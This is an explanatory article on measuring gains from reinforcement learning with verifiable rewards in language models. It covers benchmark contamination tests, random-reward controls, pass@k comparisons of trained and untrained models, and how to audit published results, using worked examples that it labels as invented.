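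The test can also miss memorized questions, so a low score from a chat model doesn't show that its pretraining data was clean. Qwen's chat template cut Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on the truncated MATH-500 questions from 53.6% to 20.2%. Post-training has a similar effect. Qwen3-8B-Base completed 32.0% of MATH-500 questions, while Qwen3-8B, which was trained from it, completed only 5.8%.

### Arithmetic generated after the model's release

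To see whether random rewards work without memorized questions, *Reasoning or Memorization?* introduces RandomCalculation, a program that generates new arithmetic problems. It starts from a pool of whole numbers from 0 to 100 and fractions, squares and cubes made from them. To build an expression with $i$ steps, it takes one existing expression with $j$ steps and another with $i-1-j$ steps, and joins them by a randomly chosen addition, subtraction, multiplication or division. That operation is the remaining step. The full collection has 1,000 problems for each length from 1 to 20 steps. One five-step problem is

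$$18^2 \Big/ \frac{34}{8} + \frac{89}{4} - \frac{49}{9} \times \frac{56}{4} + 62^2 \approx 3866.263.$$

Models rarely get every decimal right, so an all-or-nothing reward would leave them with few successes to learn from. The correct-reward run uses a graded reward instead. For a model's answer $a$ and the true answer $b$,

$$r = 1 - 0.5\min(|a-b|,\,1) - 0.5\min\left(\frac{|a-b|}{|b|+\epsilon},\,1\right),$$

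where $\epsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. In the example, an answer that is off by 0.5 earns 0.75, and one that is off by 10 still earns 0.499. A rough estimate of a large number earns almost half the reward, so an average reward of 0.5 doesn't mean that half the answers are right.

The experiment trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 700 problems and tested it on 300 others, separately for five-step and ten-step problems. With correct rewards, performance rose steadily and passed the untrained model's average best reward in 16 attempts. With random rewards, or with the model's own wrong majority answers as labels, training was unstable and brought at most marginal gains, which faded on the ten-step problems. Inverted rewards, which favour wrong answers, made performance collapse. The rewards ranked similarly for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, but even correct rewards did not take it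 past its best of 16 attempts.

*Reasoning or Memorization?* concludes that random rewards improve Qwen's MATH-500 scores mainly because of contamination, not because Qwen is strong in mathematics. It argues that if mathematical strength were enough, random rewards should also help on uncontaminated problems.

That argument is weakened because the two tests differ in more than whether the model had seen the questions. Long decimal arithmetic is a different task from competition mathematics, and Qwen's tendency to write Python may be little help when the model has to work out every digit itself. The code explanation therefore also predicts a small gain on RandomCalculation. Random-reward results also vary so much between seeds that a few flat curves can't establish that the average gain is zero.

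The paper also compares each model's responses before and after training. With random rewards, their overlap on a scale from 0 to 1 was 0.60 on MATH-500 and about 0.25 on RandomCalculation. The paper interprets the higher overlap on MATH-500 as recall of stored solutions. But overlap may also depend on the type of problem, since two solutions to a standard algebra problem can share most of their wording, while two long calculations share little text once one digit differs.

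### Looking for recall inside the model

In *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, Yan, Li and colleagues (2026) compared Qwen2.5-Math-7B before and after spurious-reward training to look for the parts of the model that retrieve memorized answers.

Yan and colleagues began with perplexity, which measures how unexpected a text is to a model. As Qwen trained with incorrect rewards, its perplexity on the MATH-500 answers fell, while its perplexity on the full text rose. In Llama and OLMo, both rose. They take Qwen's pattern as a sign that training strengthens a shortcut from the question to a stored answer and makes the model worse at handling language in general.

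The model processes text in 28 successive layers, each with an attention part, which moves information between words, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which researchers often regard as a store of facts. To locate the shortcut, Yan and colleagues copied internal activity from the trained model into the untrained one, layer by layer, and measured how much of the trained model's accuracy this restored. Copying MLP activity restored more than copying attention activity, and the effect stayed high up to layer 20 before dropping sharply at layer 21. They propose that layers 18–20 trigger recall and that later layers, starting with 21 and 22, adapt the model's processing to the recalled answer.

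Yan and colleagues then restored the original weights of some of the trained model's MLPs. The table shows accuracy on questions they call leaked, meaning the model got them wrong before training and right afterwards.

| Model | MATH-500, leaked | Minerva Math, leaked |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | 98% | 88% |
| Trained, with original weights in layers 21–22 | 92% | 78% |
| Trained, with original weights in layers 18–20 | 86% | 72% |
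| Untrained | 78% | 50% |

Restoring layers 18–20 removed 12 points of the 20-point gap between the trained and untrained models on MATH-500, and 16 points of the 38-point gap on Minerva Math. Accuracy barely changed on questions the model had answered correctly all along. This is causal evidence that the changes in those layers contribute to the gain. They are not sufficient, because a model with trained weights only in layers 18–22 scored 46% on Minerva Math, below the untrained model's 50%. The samples also seem small, since every percentage is even, as it would be with 50 questions. A 12-point drop would then be six questions.

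The evidence that these layers retrieve *memorized answers* is weaker. A question also counts as leaked if training repaired the model's answer format or made it switch to code. The untrained model scored 78% on MATH-500 questions that it had supposedly got wrong, so the label must depend partly on the test conditions. Yan and colleagues attribute the 78% to contamination that predates training. The layers also mattered on Minerva Math, where the partial-prompt test found almost no memorized questions in the untrained model.

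Yan and colleagues also scaled the activity of ten neurons in a layer. At layer 18, turning them down lowered accuracy by 3.8 points and turning them up raised it by 4.4. But the neurons were chosen partly because their output overlapped with the correct answer, so amplifying them could push the model toward that answer whether or not it had memorized the question. Accuracy also changed by similar amounts at other layers when they scanned all 28.

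In the most selective test, a classifier used layer 19 to flag questions that looked leaked, and the intervention turned down 50 neurons only for flagged questions. The classifier flagged 79 of 128 MATH-500 questions that the model had answered correctly only after training. With the intervention, the model lost 19 correct answers, and accuracy on the 128 questions fell from 100% to 85.2%. The classifier flagged no questions from AIME 2025 or LiveMathBench, so the intervention never ran on them and accuracy stayed the same. Since all 128 MATH-500 answers started out correct, any disturbance could only lower the score. Turning down 50 random neurons on the same 79 questions would show how much of the loss is specific to the chosen neurons.

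The result also held only partly in other models. Restoring the same layers in Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B cut its correct answers from 15 to 1 on 38 leaked questions. But Qwen3-8B, which also completes truncated questions, did not show the same pattern when Yan and colleagues copied activity between models. Repeating the interventions on the same questions with new numbers would be a stronger test, because losing a stored answer should reduce accuracy much more on the originals than on the new versions.

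### How much contamination can explain

Contamination can't be the only cause of gains from random rewards, because Mao and colleagues found such gains on newly generated arithmetic and Chen and colleagues found them in Llama and QwQ models. In Wu and colleagues' tests, random rewards also raised scores on the Operation puzzles by 26.4 points for Qwen2.5-7B and 8.8 for Llama, although neither model could complete any of the truncated questions from that set.

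Format may explain some of this. On the Operation puzzles, a format reward raised Llama's score by 8.4 points, almost as much as random rewards did. It raised Qwen's by 10.0, a smaller share of Qwen's gain. Yan and colleagues also accept that training can help without recall. On LiveMathBench, the model improved on the same questions under correct, incorrect and random rewards, and Yan and colleagues suggest that it had learned to lay out its solutions better or to use abilities it already had.

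These findings are compatible if training without useful rewards can make several existing behaviours more reliable, including finishing an answer, writing code and reproducing a memorized solution. Qwen2.5-Math-7B has room to improve in all three on MATH-500. Improving one behaviour can also improve another, since a model that stops repeating itself will complete more of the solutions it has memorized. None of these studies measures how many of the 21.4 points from random rewards depend on memory. The partial-prompt test shows that the model has memorized many of the questions, but not that it would fail to solve them if it hadn't.

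Gupta and Joshi note that the competing studies agree that any reward can look useful when a benchmark is older than the model. The final version of *Reasoning or Memorization?*, published at the AAAI conference in March 2026, recommends using clean benchmarks and, where possible, several model families.

### Running a clean test

The partial-prompt test needs no training and takes one short completion per question, so a researcher can run it on every benchmark and starting model. It works best on the base model, without a template, with questions cut between words at 60% and 40% of their length. Running the test on a benchmark released after the model shows how often the model completes questions by guessing.

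If the test finds memorized questions, the researcher can split the benchmark into questions the model completes and questions it doesn't, then compare the gain in the two groups. A gain confined to the completed questions suggests recall. The split is imperfect because a model can know a question in a different wording and fail to complete the benchmark's version.

To avoid questions the model saw in pretraining, researchers can test it on questions written after its data cutoff. If the developer hasn't published a cutoff, the model's release date is a safe substitute. Most of the spurious-reward gains disappeared on AIME 2025, but new competitions like it have few questions, so researchers need to combine several recent sources. They should also search for older versions of the problems, because question writers sometimes reuse ideas.

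Researchers can generate as many test questions as they like, but Mao and colleagues warn that using a template doesn't guarantee that none of the questions appear in a large training corpus. An exact match is unlikely if the questions use large numbers and take several steps. The test should partly measure whether a model can apply a known method to a new problem, so familiarity with the general method doesn't count as contamination.

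Changing the numbers in existing questions keeps the subject and style of the original benchmark. In the question about $2^{24}$, the answer is the number of divisors of 24 other than 1, which is 7. If the exponent becomes 36, the answer becomes 8, and a model that still answers 7 may be reciting. If the exponent becomes 30, the answer is still 7, so a model reciting the old answer would be marked correct. Each new version needs a recomputed answer and checks that the answer has changed and that the question is about as hard as before.

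Rewording a question without changing its numbers tests whether the model depends on the exact text. A drop in accuracy isn't proof of memorization, though, because new wording can also change a model's strategy, as it did with Qwen2.5-Math-7B's use of Python.

Finally, the old and new tests should be equally difficult. Scores from the model under study can't establish this, because memory inflates its score on the old test. New questions on which it scored just as well would be too easy. Researchers can instead use a reference model that completes few of the old questions from memory, such as Llama-3.1-8B for MATH-500. If that model scores about the same on both tests, they are roughly matched in difficulty.

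### Reading the result

Suppose a researcher compares a new reward with random rewards on an old benchmark and two fresh tests, each with 500 questions. These are invented scores:

| Model | Old benchmark | Fresh test, matched | Fresh test, harder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 40% | 40% | 10% |
| Untrained model | 60% | 48% | 14% |
| After random rewards | 72% | 50% | 15% |
| After the new reward | 78% | 60% | 16% |

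The reference model scores equally well on the old and matched tests, but the untrained model scores 12 points lower on the matched one. Memorization of the old questions is a likely reason, especially if the untrained model can also complete the text of many of them.

Random rewards add 12 points on the old benchmark and 2 on the matched test. Each gain has a standard error of about 2 points, so the 10-point difference has a standard error of about 3. A difference that large is unlikely to be due to chance in which questions were chosen, and it fits recall. If random rewards had also added about 12 points on the matched test, the gain would not have depended on memorized questions, and the researcher would look at format or strategy next.

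The new reward adds 18 points on the old benchmark and 12 on the matched test. But it beats random rewards by 10 points on the matched test and by 6 on the old benchmark, so the old benchmark understated how useful the new reward was.

The harder test provides almost no evidence about contamination because its questions are too hard to show the gain from either reward. Random rewards add only 1 point on it, and the new reward adds only 2, compared with 12 on the matched test. Without the matched test for comparison, the 1-point gain could be mistaken for proof that the earlier gain from random rewards was memorization.

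## Testing whether the trained model solves problems the untrained one cannot

A gain can pass all the earlier checks even if the model has learned no new ability, because it may only be solving on its first attempt questions it used to solve once in twenty attempts. To test for this, a researcher gives the trained and untrained models many attempts at each question and compares which questions each model solves at least once.

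### Counting successes over many attempts

If a model has probability $p$ of solving a question on one attempt, its pass@k on that question is $1-(1-p)^k$. Take an untrained model with a 2% chance on every question, and a trained one with a 95% chance on 60% of the questions and no chance on the rest:

| Model | Pass@1 | Pass@16 | Pass@46 | Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 2.0% | 27.6% | 60.5% | 99.4% |
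| Trained | 57.0% | 60.0% | 60.0% | 60.0% |

Training raised single-attempt accuracy by 55 points, but the trained model solves no questions that the untrained model couldn't, and it can no longer solve 40% of the questions. When both models get more than 46 attempts at each question, the untrained model solves more of them.

In practice $p$ is unknown, so a tester samples $n$ responses to each question and counts the correct ones, $c$. The standard estimator comes from *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021):

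$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

The fraction is the chance that $k$ responses drawn from the $n$ are all wrong. With one correct response among ten and $k = 5$, 126 of the 252 possible sets of five miss the correct one, so pass@5 is 50%. Putting the measured 10% success rate into $1-(1-p)^k$ instead gives 41%, and this shortcut underestimates pass@k on average.

The tester applies the estimator to each question separately, then averages the results. Starting from the overall accuracy instead can badly inflate the result. The trained model's 57% accuracy would imply a pass@4 of 97%, when the true figure is 60%.

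### Where the curves cross

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared many released models with the models they were trained from. On six mathematics benchmarks, they compared Qwen2.5 base models from 7B to 32B and Llama-3.1-8B with versions trained with GRPO. They also tested Oat-Zero-7B, the 32B DAPO model, two code models and a model that solves geometry problems from images. Both models in each pair got the same prompt, a temperature of 0.6 and up to 16,384 tokens in the mathematics tests.

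The trained models scored higher with one attempt, but the starting models caught up somewhere between tens and hundreds of attempts and then overtook them. With 128 attempts on Minerva Math, the 32B starting model scored about 9 points higher than its trained version.

Yue and colleagues list the AIME 2024 questions that Qwen2.5-7B solved with and without training. The untrained model solved 23 of 30, and the trained model solved 19 of those 23 and no others. On a slice of about 50 programming problems, a trained code model gained one problem and lost four. Few problems changed in either comparison. If gains and losses were equally likely, the four changes on AIME would all go the same way one time in eight.

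A poor prompt can't explain the untrained models' lead. Without worked examples, Qwen2.5-7B scored only 34.5% on MATH-500, about half the 67.6% that *Reasoning or Memorization?* measured without a template. This low score exaggerates the gain from training at one attempt. A poor prompt should also lower the untrained model's score at many attempts, yet the model still did well there.

The lead is less general than the paper's summary suggests, though. Yue and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-7B themselves on 2,000 questions from Omni-MATH, a set of olympiad-level problems, and tested it on 821 others:

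| GRPO steps | Pass@1, training questions | Pass@1, test questions | Pass@256, test questions | Pass@256, MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 10.2% | 69.1% | 96.2% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 25.1% | 68.3% | 97.2% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 27.1% | 66.6% | 96.0% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 28.3% | 63.9% | 95.4% |

At step 150, pass@256 had barely changed. Models trained with three of the six algorithms ended above the untrained model on the Omni-MATH test, by at most 0.6 points. Pass@256 fell clearly only later, while accuracy rose by 16.4 points on the training questions but only 3.2 on the test questions. Overfitting to the 2,000 training questions is a plausible cause, so the drop may be due more to long training on a small data set than to reinforcement learning in general.

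Distillation, which trains a small model on solutions written by a stronger one, gave a different result. DeepSeek's 7B distilled model scored well above Qwen2.5-Math-7B at every number of attempts. Pass@k can therefore detect when training widens the range of questions a model solves. The gain depended on a stronger teacher, as it did with other fine-tuned models.

### Questions gained and questions lost

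Two models can have the same pass@k but solve different questions. In *The Invisible Leash?*, Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) therefore sorted the questions into four groups: solved by both models, gained in training, lost in training, and solved by neither. For the first three models in the table, they sampled 8,192 responses per mathematics question and 2,048 per question in other subjects. For OLMo-2, they sampled 256.

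| Trained model | Both | Gained | Lost | Neither | Net loss divided by standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL-1.5B-v2 | 2,388 | 48 | 175 | 793 | 8.5 |
| AceReason-Nemotron-7B | 2,715 | 28 | 56 | 605 | 3.1 |
| Skywork-OR1-7B | 2,685 | 26 | 86 | 607 | 5.7 |
| OLMo-2-1B | 761 | 83 | 104 | 599 | 1.5 |

The last column is the net loss divided by $\sqrt{\text{gained} + \text{lost}}$, which is the standard error of the net loss if training made gains and losses equally likely. All four models lost more questions than they gained, but OLMo-2's net loss could be due to chance.

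The first model comes from ProRL (2025), an Nvidia project that argues the opposite view. Its developers suspected that earlier experiments had found no new abilities because they covered only one subject and stopped too soon. They trained R1-Distill-1.5B for much longer on a wider range of tasks, and periodically replaced the frozen reference copy in the KL penalty so that the model could keep changing. They reported new reasoning patterns, along with some losses in pass@k. Four of them also co-wrote *The Invisible Leash?*.

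Of the 48 questions ProRL gained, 39 were outside mathematics. The strongest evidence for new ability comes from Reasoning Gym, a collection of programs that generate puzzles. However, ProRL's training data included puzzles of the same types from this collection.

| Puzzle | Untrained, 1 attempt | ProRL, 1 attempt | Largest number of attempts | Untrained | ProRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colouring a 20-vertex graph | 0.0% | 88.1% | 4,096 | 90.1% | 100% |
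| Boxnet | 2.4% | 9.7% | 16,384 | 34.5% | 49.2% |
| Dice probabilities | 0.0% | 18.0% | 8,192 | 100% | 100% |
| Family relationships | 14.0% | 84.0% | 1,024 | 100% | 88.0% |
| Counting legs | 4.0% | 28.0% | 1,024 | 40.0% | 30.0% |

On the dice puzzles, the untrained model had solved only 54% after 2,048 attempts, while ProRL had reached 100% with far fewer. Anyone who stopped there would have reported a large new ability, but the gap was gone by 8,192 attempts. The gap on 20-vertex graphs might also close with more attempts.

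Boxnet is a stronger case because ProRL's lead was still 15 points after 16,384 attempts. Boxnet requires answers in JSON, a structured data format that the untrained model often got slightly wrong. Wu, Xuan and colleagues repaired such answers before scoring them, but the gap remained. They suggest that ProRL may have become better at combining steps it could already do separately, or at producing the required format.

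A language model gives every possible response some probability, however small, so "cannot solve" always means "did not solve within this many attempts". Solving the graph puzzles may therefore not be a new ability, since the untrained model might have solved them with more attempts. For anyone who uses the model, though, going from almost no success to 88% success on the first attempt is close to a new ability.

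Training doesn't have to reduce the number of questions a model can solve. Wu, Xuan and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on one data set with DAPO and, separately, with supervised fine-tuning. On Minerva Math, the DAPO model scored 40.8% with one attempt per question, and the fine-tuned model scored 36.0%. With 256 attempts, the fine-tuned model reached 66.9%, the untrained model 63.2% and the DAPO model 55.2%.

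### Lucky answers and correct reasoning

Random guessing among the 1,000 possible AIME answers would find the right one within 256 attempts 23% of the time, within 1,024 attempts 64% of the time, and within 8,192 attempts almost always. Models don't guess evenly, but pass@k on AIME at very large k is weak evidence that a model can solve the questions.

Guessing also favours the untrained model, because its answers usually vary more. ProRL's final answers were much less varied than its starting model's, so it tried fewer different numbers. A trained model can therefore make fewer lucky guesses and appear to have lost ability. But this can't explain all of the losses, because the first ProRL version gained 16 problems and lost 37 across three coding benchmarks, and guessing is nearly useless when code has to pass a set of tests.

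In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026) count a response as a success only if both its reasoning and its final answer are correct. They call this measure CoT-Pass@K, where CoT stands for "chain of thought", the reasoning a model writes before its answer. One of their examples asks about all rhombuses with corners on a certain hyperbola. The untrained model wrongly assumes that the rhombus is a square and misplaces its centre, but still gets the right answer, 480.

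One study compared Qwen2.5-32B with the DAPO model trained from it, using an 8B DeepSeek model to check each solution three times. Under ordinary pass@k, the untrained model caught up, as Yue and colleagues had found. Under CoT-Pass@K, which also requires valid reasoning, the trained model stayed clearly ahead on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 up to 1,024 attempts. The gap was largest on AIME 2025, which neither model can have memorized. On MATH-500 and AMC 2023, the untrained model could already solve most questions with valid reasoning, and on Minerva Math training brought no improvement.

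The strength of this evidence depends on the checking model. If it wrongly accepts 1% of flawed solutions, a model that reaches the correct answer to a question 100 times through flawed reasoning has a 63% chance of getting at least one solution accepted. Requiring all three checks to pass reduces this risk, but the same checking model is likely to repeat its errors across checks. It may also be more likely to accept solutions written in the trained model's style. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that training may have taught the model to write solutions in which this checker finds no errors. They read many of the disputed cases and agreed with the rejections.

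Checking solutions by hand requires judgment about what counts as correct. Yue and colleagues read the solutions to the GSM8K questions that each model rarely got right. The untrained model had at least one valid solution for 24 of 25 questions, and the trained one for 23 of 25. They also print two AIME solutions as examples of the untrained model's correct reasoning, but one contains two arithmetic errors. It adds 195, 367, 562 and 900 to get 1,924 instead of 2,024, then subtracts 805 instead of 905. The errors cancel, so the final answer of 73 is right. Two careful readers could disagree about whether to count a solution with a sound method but wrong arithmetic.

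Wen and colleagues got mixed results at 7B. In mathematics, Skywork's trained model had no clear advantage over its distilled starting model at large k, even when answers counted only if the reasoning was correct. In programming, AceReason-Nemotron-7B stayed ahead of the same starting model up to 1,024 attempts on most versions of LiveCodeBench. Wu, Xuan and colleagues tested the same pair with 2,048 attempts and found no advantage. On version 5, the trained model solved five problems that the starting model didn't, and the starting model solved six that the trained model didn't. On version 6, those counts were one and two. The larger number of attempts and different test settings may each explain some of the difference between the two studies.

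Wen and colleagues also prove that rewarding right answers can favour right reasoning, provided that correct reasoning leads to right answers more often than flawed reasoning does. Suppose 20% of responses reason correctly, and 90% of those get the right answer, compared with 10% of those with flawed reasoning. In a large GRPO group, correct reasoning then has an average advantage of +1.46 and flawed reasoning −0.36. The proof shows that existing correct reasoning becomes more common, which is compatible with Yue and colleagues' view that training adds nothing new.

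In practice, the reward leaves many reasoning flaws in place. When Wen and colleagues repeated the DAPO training, the model learned to answer most of its training questions correctly nearly every time, but on a typical question about 30% of those correct answers still had faulty reasoning. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) examines the same problem on 40 Reasoning Gym tasks. On some, such as advanced geometry, training produced intermediate calculations that a reader can check and that affect the final answer, but as the title indicates, training does not guarantee this result.

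### When the untrained model almost never succeeds

The best test for a new ability is a task that the untrained model almost always fails. But GRPO gets little training signal from such a task, because few groups contain a correct rollout. *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (2026) proves for a simple task that the success of training can depend on how often the starting model chooses the right operation. If it does so too rarely, wrong steps that happen to end in a right answer can earn enough reward that the model learns them instead.

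*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that a model may start solving long problems by getting better at short ones. Suppose a solution needs 20 steps, all of them correct. A model that gets each step right 70% of the time solves the whole problem on 0.08% of attempts, and has only an 18% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts. If practice on easier problems raises the rate per step to 95%, it solves the problem on 36% of attempts. Most tests would count the problem as newly solved, even though the model could already do every step. Part of the dispute over new abilities is therefore about whether "new ability" refers to steps or to whole solutions.

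*RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) examines models' internal representations instead. It concludes that training changes which outputs a model produces but leaves its representations of arithmetic errors largely unchanged. The 20-step example suggests that a model could begin to solve long problems without any change in those representations.

*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracked questions that the starting model had failed all 256 times and found that some became solvable during training. That result needs a control, because some would have seemed solvable when sampled again, even without training. A question with a true success rate of 0.5% has a 28% chance of producing no success in 256 attempts, and a 72% chance of producing at least one in the next 256. Sampling the starting model a second time would show how many questions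 change by chance.

A second experiment in the same paper is more convincing. Training only on questions with no success in eight rollouts raised pass@256 above the starting model's on difficult benchmarks. (Under plain GRPO, such questions contribute to training only once a later rollout succeeds.) Training on questions with more successes lowered pass@256, and in some cases the drop grew with the success rate. This suggests that models lose the ability to solve some questions partly because they keep training on ones they can already solve.

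Another approach is to help the model reach its first success. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) uses pass@k to find questions slightly beyond the model's ability, adds a little guidance from a teacher model, and then continues reinforcement learning. It reports that the trained model solves questions its base model did not. Because the teacher supplied some of the information, the result supports the combined method and can't be credited to the reward alone.

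### Temperature and very large k

Pass@k depends on temperature because a higher temperature varies the responses, which gives a model more chances to find a correct answer. Reinforcement learning usually makes a model's output less varied, so using the same temperature for both models can put the trained one at a disadvantage. Yue and colleagues raised the trained model's temperature until its output entropy matched the untrained model's, from 0.6 to 0.9 on AMC 2023. The trained model's pass@k improved slightly but stayed below the untrained model's. The untrained model got worse above a temperature of 1.0. Each model should therefore use the temperature that gives it the highest pass@k at the $k$ under study, chosen on separate questions.

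One correct response among 8,192 is useful only if there is a way to identify it. Unit tests can do this for code, and proof checkers can for formal proofs. For most other questions, the user sees one answer, so pass@1 or majority voting better reflects what they get. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) points out that extra attempts help most on questions a model solves only occasionally. If training makes the model stop solving those questions, it becomes less useful for search, even if its first answers improve. The paper recommends listing the questions that the starting model solved and the trained model no longer solves, and reports that most of its own method's advantage came from preventing such losses.

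### Running the comparison

The test needs questions whose answers are hard to guess, such as programs, long expressions or large numbers. The questions should also be new to both models. Both models get the same answer parser and the same number of attempts, and each gets the prompt that works best for it. Even with equal attempts, one model can use more compute than the other. In tests by Wu, Xuan and colleagues, the DAPO model's responses averaged 4,989 tokens and its starting model's averaged 1,426, so the starting model could have made about 3.5 attempts with the tokens the DAPO model used for one. A second comparison at equal total tokens shows whether this difference affects the result.

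The untrained model's majority vote is a useful baseline for the trained model's single answer. If voting over 64 responses matches the trained model's pass@1, training has mainly made the model give its most common answer more reliably. Saving 63 responses per question is useful, but it isn't evidence of new ability. Voting can't replace pass@k, because it misses a correct answer whenever a wrong one is more common.

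Suppose a researcher samples 256 responses from each model to each of 200 new questions. Both models solve 120 questions, only the trained one solves 18, only the untrained one solves 6, and neither solves 56. Coverage rises from 63% to 69%. The paired formula gives this 6-point gain a standard error of 2.4 points and a 95% interval from 1.3 to 10.7 points.

That interval supports a gain in coverage overall, but not all 18 questions are new abilities. If both models solve a question on 0.5% of attempts, it has a 20% chance of appearing newly solved and the same chance of appearing newly lost. The number of correct responses to each question helps to separate real changes from chance:

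| Untrained | Trained | Evidence that the success rate rose |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 256 | 1 of 256 | Almost none |
| 0 of 256 | 6 of 256 | Significant for a single question chosen in advance |
| 0 of 256 | 13 of 256 | Significant even after correcting for 200 questions |

If the untrained model fails all $n$ attempts at a question, its true success rate on that question is below $1 - 0.05^{1/n}$, or roughly $3/n$, with 95% confidence. For 256 attempts the limit is 1.2%, so the model could still solve the question once in a hundred tries.

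The researcher can lower this limit by sampling the untrained model another 4,096 times on each of the 18 questions, and should also take fresh samples from the trained model, because its first samples helped select those questions. Suppose the untrained model now solves 11 of the 18. On each of the other seven, its success rate is probably below 0.07%. If the trained model solves those seven on 15% of its fresh attempts, training has raised the success rate about 200-fold or more. Finally, the researcher should read the untrained model's failed attempts on those seven questions. If the parser rejected a correct solution because of its format, the apparent new ability on that question would be only a format repair.

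## Reporting a result and auditing a published one

Suppose a team publishes a paper in which a 1.5B model, trained with a new reward, improves from 36% to 70% on a 500-question mathematics test. The team says the reward teaches the model to reason and works better than rewarding correct answers. They trained each model once and published only the total scores.

The 34-point gain cannot settle either claim. Each one is about a different comparison, so each needs its own control.

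### Matching the controls to the claim

| Claim | Training arms | Tests | Runs | Result that would refute it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| This reward is informative | New reward, random rewards, format reward | New questions, with a well-prompted baseline | At least three per arm, more if random rewards give varied results | Random or format rewards do as well |
| This data matters | New questions, an equal number of ordinary questions, one question | Subjects that the data covers and subjects that it doesn't | At least three per arm, with different draws of the data | Ordinary questions or a single question do as well |
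| This algorithm is better | New and standard algorithms, with equal tuning and equal rollouts | A mix of benchmarks fixed in advance | Enough to detect the claimed gain, often more than five per arm | The interval excludes any gain large enough to matter |
| The model learned something new | New training and a control training, both compared with the untrained model | New questions with answers that are hard to guess, at large k | One to show that it can happen, several to credit the method | The untrained model solves the same questions with more attempts |

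We can conclude that a control does as well as the new reward only if the confidence interval around the difference is narrow. If the new reward beats random rewards by 4 points, with an interval from −1 to +9, the claim that the new reward is better is unsupported but not refuted.

With the saved rollouts and rewards, a reader can partly check the first claim without training a model, by comparing the average reward of right and wrong answers to the same question. If the averages are equal, the reward does not favour correct answers, and the gain probably has another source. If they differ, the control runs are still necessary, because the model may have improved for other reasons.

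The treatment and control arms need equal amounts of data to support a claim about data. *When a Data Artifact Isn't a Shortcut* (2026) trains Qwen3-1.7B on 1,000 questions per subject area in each arm, so the amount of data can't explain a difference between them. Each arm runs for 60 steps on a single 16 GB graphics card, so this kind of control doesn't require a large laboratory.

Claims about algorithms usually concern small gains, so they need the most runs. *DataFlex-RL* (Liang, Chen et al., 2026) tested 11 methods of selecting, weighting or mixing training data on Qwen2.5-7B, with 12 seeds each. Ordinary GRPO raised the average score from 42.0% to 49.8%, but none of the 11 methods clearly improved on its control. One method led the other selection methods with the first three seeds but was 0.4 points below ordinary GRPO with all 12. The intervals still leave room for small gains, and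 the paper does not claim that the methods are equivalent.

Liang and colleagues' results also show why a baseline should come from the same set of runs. Their two controls both drew equally on mathematics, logic and science, but averaged 49.8% and 49.0%. The three methods that adjust the mix of subjects scored between 49.2% and 49.6%, above one control and below the other. They compared these methods with the 49.0% control, which came from the same set of runs.

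The choice of benchmarks can reverse a ranking too. When Liang and colleagues ranked nine versions of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on six mostly mathematical benchmarks and then on all 12, the two rankings had a correlation of −0.33. Researchers who choose benchmarks after seeing the scores can therefore often find a set that favours their method.

### What survives in the invented paper

Suppose that auditors obtain the invented paper's model and training code. They find a fair prompt for the untrained model and train five runs with each of three rewards. These numbers are also invented:

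| Model | Score | Change from the row above | 95% interval for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, paper's prompt | 36% | | |
| Untrained, fair prompt | 60% | +24 | |
| Random rewards | 64% | +4 | 2.1 to 5.9 |
| Correct-answer rewards | 69% | +5 | 2.8 to 7.2 |
| New reward | 70% | +1 | −1.2 to 3.2 |

Scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of 1.5 points. That is more than Zheng and colleagues found for 7B code models but realistic for agents: *DAGent* (2026) reports values of up to 1.6 points for an 8B research agent. The difference between two five-run averages has a standard error of 1.5 × √(2/5) = 0.95 points. With so few runs the multiplier is 2.31, so the interval extends about 2.2 points to each side. (The intervals cover luck in training, not the choice of test questions.)

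The evidence does not support the claim that the new reward is better than correct-answer rewards. The 1-point advantage could easily be luck, and confirming it would take about 35 runs per arm.

The audit still supports a weaker version of the claim that the reward is informative, since the new reward beats random rewards by 6 points (interval 3.8 to 8.2). A format-reward arm would show whether the useful information concerns correctness or only layout. The audit doesn't test whether the model learned something new, because that requires many attempts per question.

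If the new reward needs no answer key, the same numbers could instead support the perhaps more useful claim that it does about as well as a reward that needs one. The interval makes a true disadvantage of more than 1.2 points unlikely.

It is tempting to say that the prompt caused 24 of the 34 points, or 71% of the gain. That share depends on the order of the comparisons. Suppose the fair prompt doesn't help the trained model, which already answers properly under the paper's prompt:

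| | Paper's prompt | Fair prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 36% | 60% |
| New reward | 70% | 70% |

Changing the prompt first adds 24 points, and training then adds 10. Training first adds 34 points, and changing the prompt then adds nothing. The prompt and the training repair the same fault, so the gain from that repair is counted under whichever comes first. The new reward's share also depends on order, because it adds 6 points to the random-reward score but only 1 to the correct-answer score.

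Auditors should start with the treatment that takes the fewest resources, because users want to know how much training adds beyond what they could get without it. They should also state the order and give all the scores, so that readers can make other comparisons.

### The position paper on hidden costs

Tu, Wu and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* that RLVR works, but that reported gains in reasoning should count as provisional until they pass a few basic controls. They released the paper in September 2025 and revised it in May 2026.

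Their "budget-matched reproductions" retest released models without retraining them. Each model gets 32 separate attempts per question, with the same answer checker and family of prompts. Of the 14 published scores they compare with their own, eight were higher than the retest score and six were lower. They warn that some of the differences arise because the original papers used other metrics or sampling settings.

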